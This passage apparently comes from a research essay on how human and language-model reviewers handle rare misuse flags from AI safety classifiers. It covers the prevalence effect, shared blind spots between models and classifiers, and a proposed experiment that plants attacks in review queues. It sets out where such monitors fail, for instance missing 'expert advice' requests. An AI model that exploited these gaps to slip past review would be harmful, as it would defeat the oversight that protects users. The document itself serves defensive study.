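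Extrapolating from those conditions is risky. In the meta-analysis, the shift towards "no threat" grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each extra percentage point between the common and the rare condition. If that relationship stayed linear, going from 2% to the 0.16% assumed for Iris would add only 0.1 standard deviations. But players of the airport phone game did far worse on items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time than on those that appeared more than 1% of the time. The effect probably grows much faster in the range where AI reviewers work, so the laboratory figures may be too optimistic.

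The older equipment in these experiments may bias the results in the other direction, because screeners whose scanners raise fewer false alarms may ignore fewer true alarms.

Much of the research on how screeners respond to alarms also comes from one group of Swiss researchers around Adrian Schwaninger, who co-authored both the 2020 and the 2022 experiments. Any quirk of the group's simulated software or of the airports it works with could affect several studies at once, though this is no reason to doubt the results. The prevalence effect is better supported, because many laboratories have found it with letters, cells and mammograms as well as bags. A company can be fairly confident that the rarity of misuse affects its reviewers, but much less confident about what share of true flags they will dismiss.

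### A language model as the second reviewer

Companies can also have a language model review flags, either before a person does or instead of one. The model doesn't tire, and if the software sends it each conversation separately, 639 earlier false flags can't make it more likely to dismiss the next one. Its instructions might still bias it toward dismissing flags if they mention how rare real threats are, or toward agreeing with the classifier if they include the classifier's verdict.

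The larger worry is that the model may make the same mistakes as the classifier. In a queue of flags, the shared mistakes that matter are false alarms, because they leave an innocent user with two verdicts against them that look independent. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven language models on news comments and found that all seven tended to mistake the word "you" for hostility. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

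| Share of harmless comments flagged | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |

Haiku's bias toward finding more toxicity deeper in a thread got worse when Haiku was also shown the comment that each reply answered. Running the same model again also helps little, since a second run changed only 2.4% of its flags. Haiku did not show this bias in conversations with chatbots, so the error may not matter for misuse review. But the seven models came from several developers, so choosing a reviewer from a different company does not guarantee different mistakes.

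When a reviewer audits traffic that the classifier did not flag, the danger is that the reviewer will miss the same misuse. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) gave six general-purpose models, all now old, 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. All six detected every request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the "expert advice" category, none detected more than 30%, and one detected only 3%. The models may have shared a weakness, or they may reasonably have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as harmful. Two specialised classifiers, which did worse than the general models in most categories, caught 43% and 47% of these requests. A weaker reviewer that makes different mistakes from the classifier can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes.

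Shared training is one way such overlaps could arise. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety classifier trained partly on labels written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 then reviewed that classifier's flags, it might approve its own mistakes. The same could happen if a Claude model reviewed flags from Anthropic's classifiers, which learned from examples that Claude had written.

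A model could still make the human reviewers' job easier. If 1 flag in 640 is real, and the model forwards 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones, 1 in 72 of the flags reviewers see would be real. They would probably miss fewer of the real flags that reach them. But the model would discard 10% of the real flags, and reviewers might defer to a flag that both the classifier and the model had upheld.

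### An experiment with AI reviewers

An AI company could test the analogy directly with 400 paid reviewers, such as content moderators and security analysts who have learned the company's rules. Each would read 400 flagged conversations over two days, at about a minute each, and decide whether to clear or escalate them. The reviewers would be in four groups:

| | Feedback after each decision | No feedback |
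|---|---|---|
| 200 real attacks in 400 flags (50%) | 100 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
| 8 real attacks in 400 flags (2%) | 100 reviewers | 100 reviewers |

Each participant should stay in one group throughout, because habits carry over. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who had received feedback when targets were rare stayed more reluctant to report a target afterwards. The researchers should tell every group roughly how common real attacks are, since working reviewers would know.

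The same eight attacks would appear at the same points in every queue, so if reviewers missed more of them when attacks were rare, the reason couldn't be that those attacks were harder. Every queue would also contain the same 40 borderline but harmless conversations. The main measure would be the share of the eight attacks each reviewer missed, and the second would be the share of the 40 borderline conversations each reviewer escalated. The software should also record how long reviewers spent and which passages they opened, to separate attacks they never saw from attacks they read and cleared.

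To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation between reviewers. In the security-alert experiment, *σ* was 0.25 for the group that saw seven true alarms each. A difference of 10 percentage points then requires 98 people per group. With 100, the experiment could also detect whether feedback changes the effect of rarity by 14 points or more. If reviewers missed equally many attacks in both conditions, the result would rule out a gap of more than about 7 points.

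If the baggage findings apply to text, reviewers will miss more of the eight attacks when attacks are rare, especially if they get feedback. If reviewers instead escalate more of the borderline conversations when attacks are rare, mainly when they get no feedback, then Levari and colleagues' ethics board is a better model of the job than an airport checkpoint.

The company could build on the open-source web application that Roden and Layman (2020) published in *Cry Wolf*. The application, which was used in the security-alert experiment, trains volunteers, shows them alerts and records the time of every decision. Roden and Layman also checked the quality of each alert by comparing the best and worst performers' results on it. At least one alert was misleading, because the worst performers got it right more often than the best. The company could use a small pilot to find and remove misleading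 conversations in the same way.

The researchers could test language models on the same 400 conversations at very little cost. They would run each model with instructions that give a rate of 50%, a rate of 2% or no rate, and with or without the classifier's verdict. If a model's answers changed, it would have some of the same weaknesses as people. The researchers should also compare how many of the classifier's false flags each model upheld with how many the human reviewers upheld.

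Even 2% is more than ten times the prevalence assumed for Iris, so the last step would be a test in the live queue. The company could plant one known attack in every 640 flags, as Evans and colleagues planted mammograms in a hospital's normal workload. At 500 flags a day, collecting 100 decisions on planted attacks would take 128 days, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 9 percentage points. Some months later, the same reviewers would judge the same attacks in a single session where half the conversations were real attacks. If they caught many more of them there, they would have been able to recognise attacks that they missed in the live queue.
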